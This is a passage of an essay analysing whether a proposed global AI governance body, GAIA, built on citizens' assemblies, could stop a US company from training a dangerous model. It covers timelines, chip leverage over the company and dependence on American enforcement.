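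The decision could also fail to stop development in other countries. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If a Chinese company was developing the same capability and its government did nothing, stopping the Californian model would delay the capability by a year at most. Amodei would try to gain more time by preventing China from getting chips, data centres and stolen models. He also welcomed the hotline that Washington and Beijing have set up for reporting AI incidents, but a warning over the hotline doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

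If a citizens' assembly under GAIA had already drawn a red line against designing dangerous viruses, the technical staff could apply it within weeks, provided they had been given access to the company. They would still have to decide whether one alarming test counted as crossing the line. If there was no red line, GAIA would need a new panel. One Project says an assembly can produce policy in weeks, but even a citizens' jury would need about four months, including preparation, and the company could finish training in that time.

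The decision would more legitimately represent the nurse in Lagos, because people like her could be members. The vaccine researchers who wanted the model might reasonably ask for a second hearing, but One Project describes no way for them to get one.

Enforcement would then depend on the United States. The company would already have its chips, so cutting off new supplies would not remove the model, and only American officials could enter its offices. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of those chips, so they could in theory punish the company without American help. But both rely on the United States for their defence, so they would be very unlikely to try.

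According to Kornbluh, Trump said in China in November that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. A later president may disagree, but under one who agreed with him, GAIA could announce its prohibition and the company could keep training anyway.
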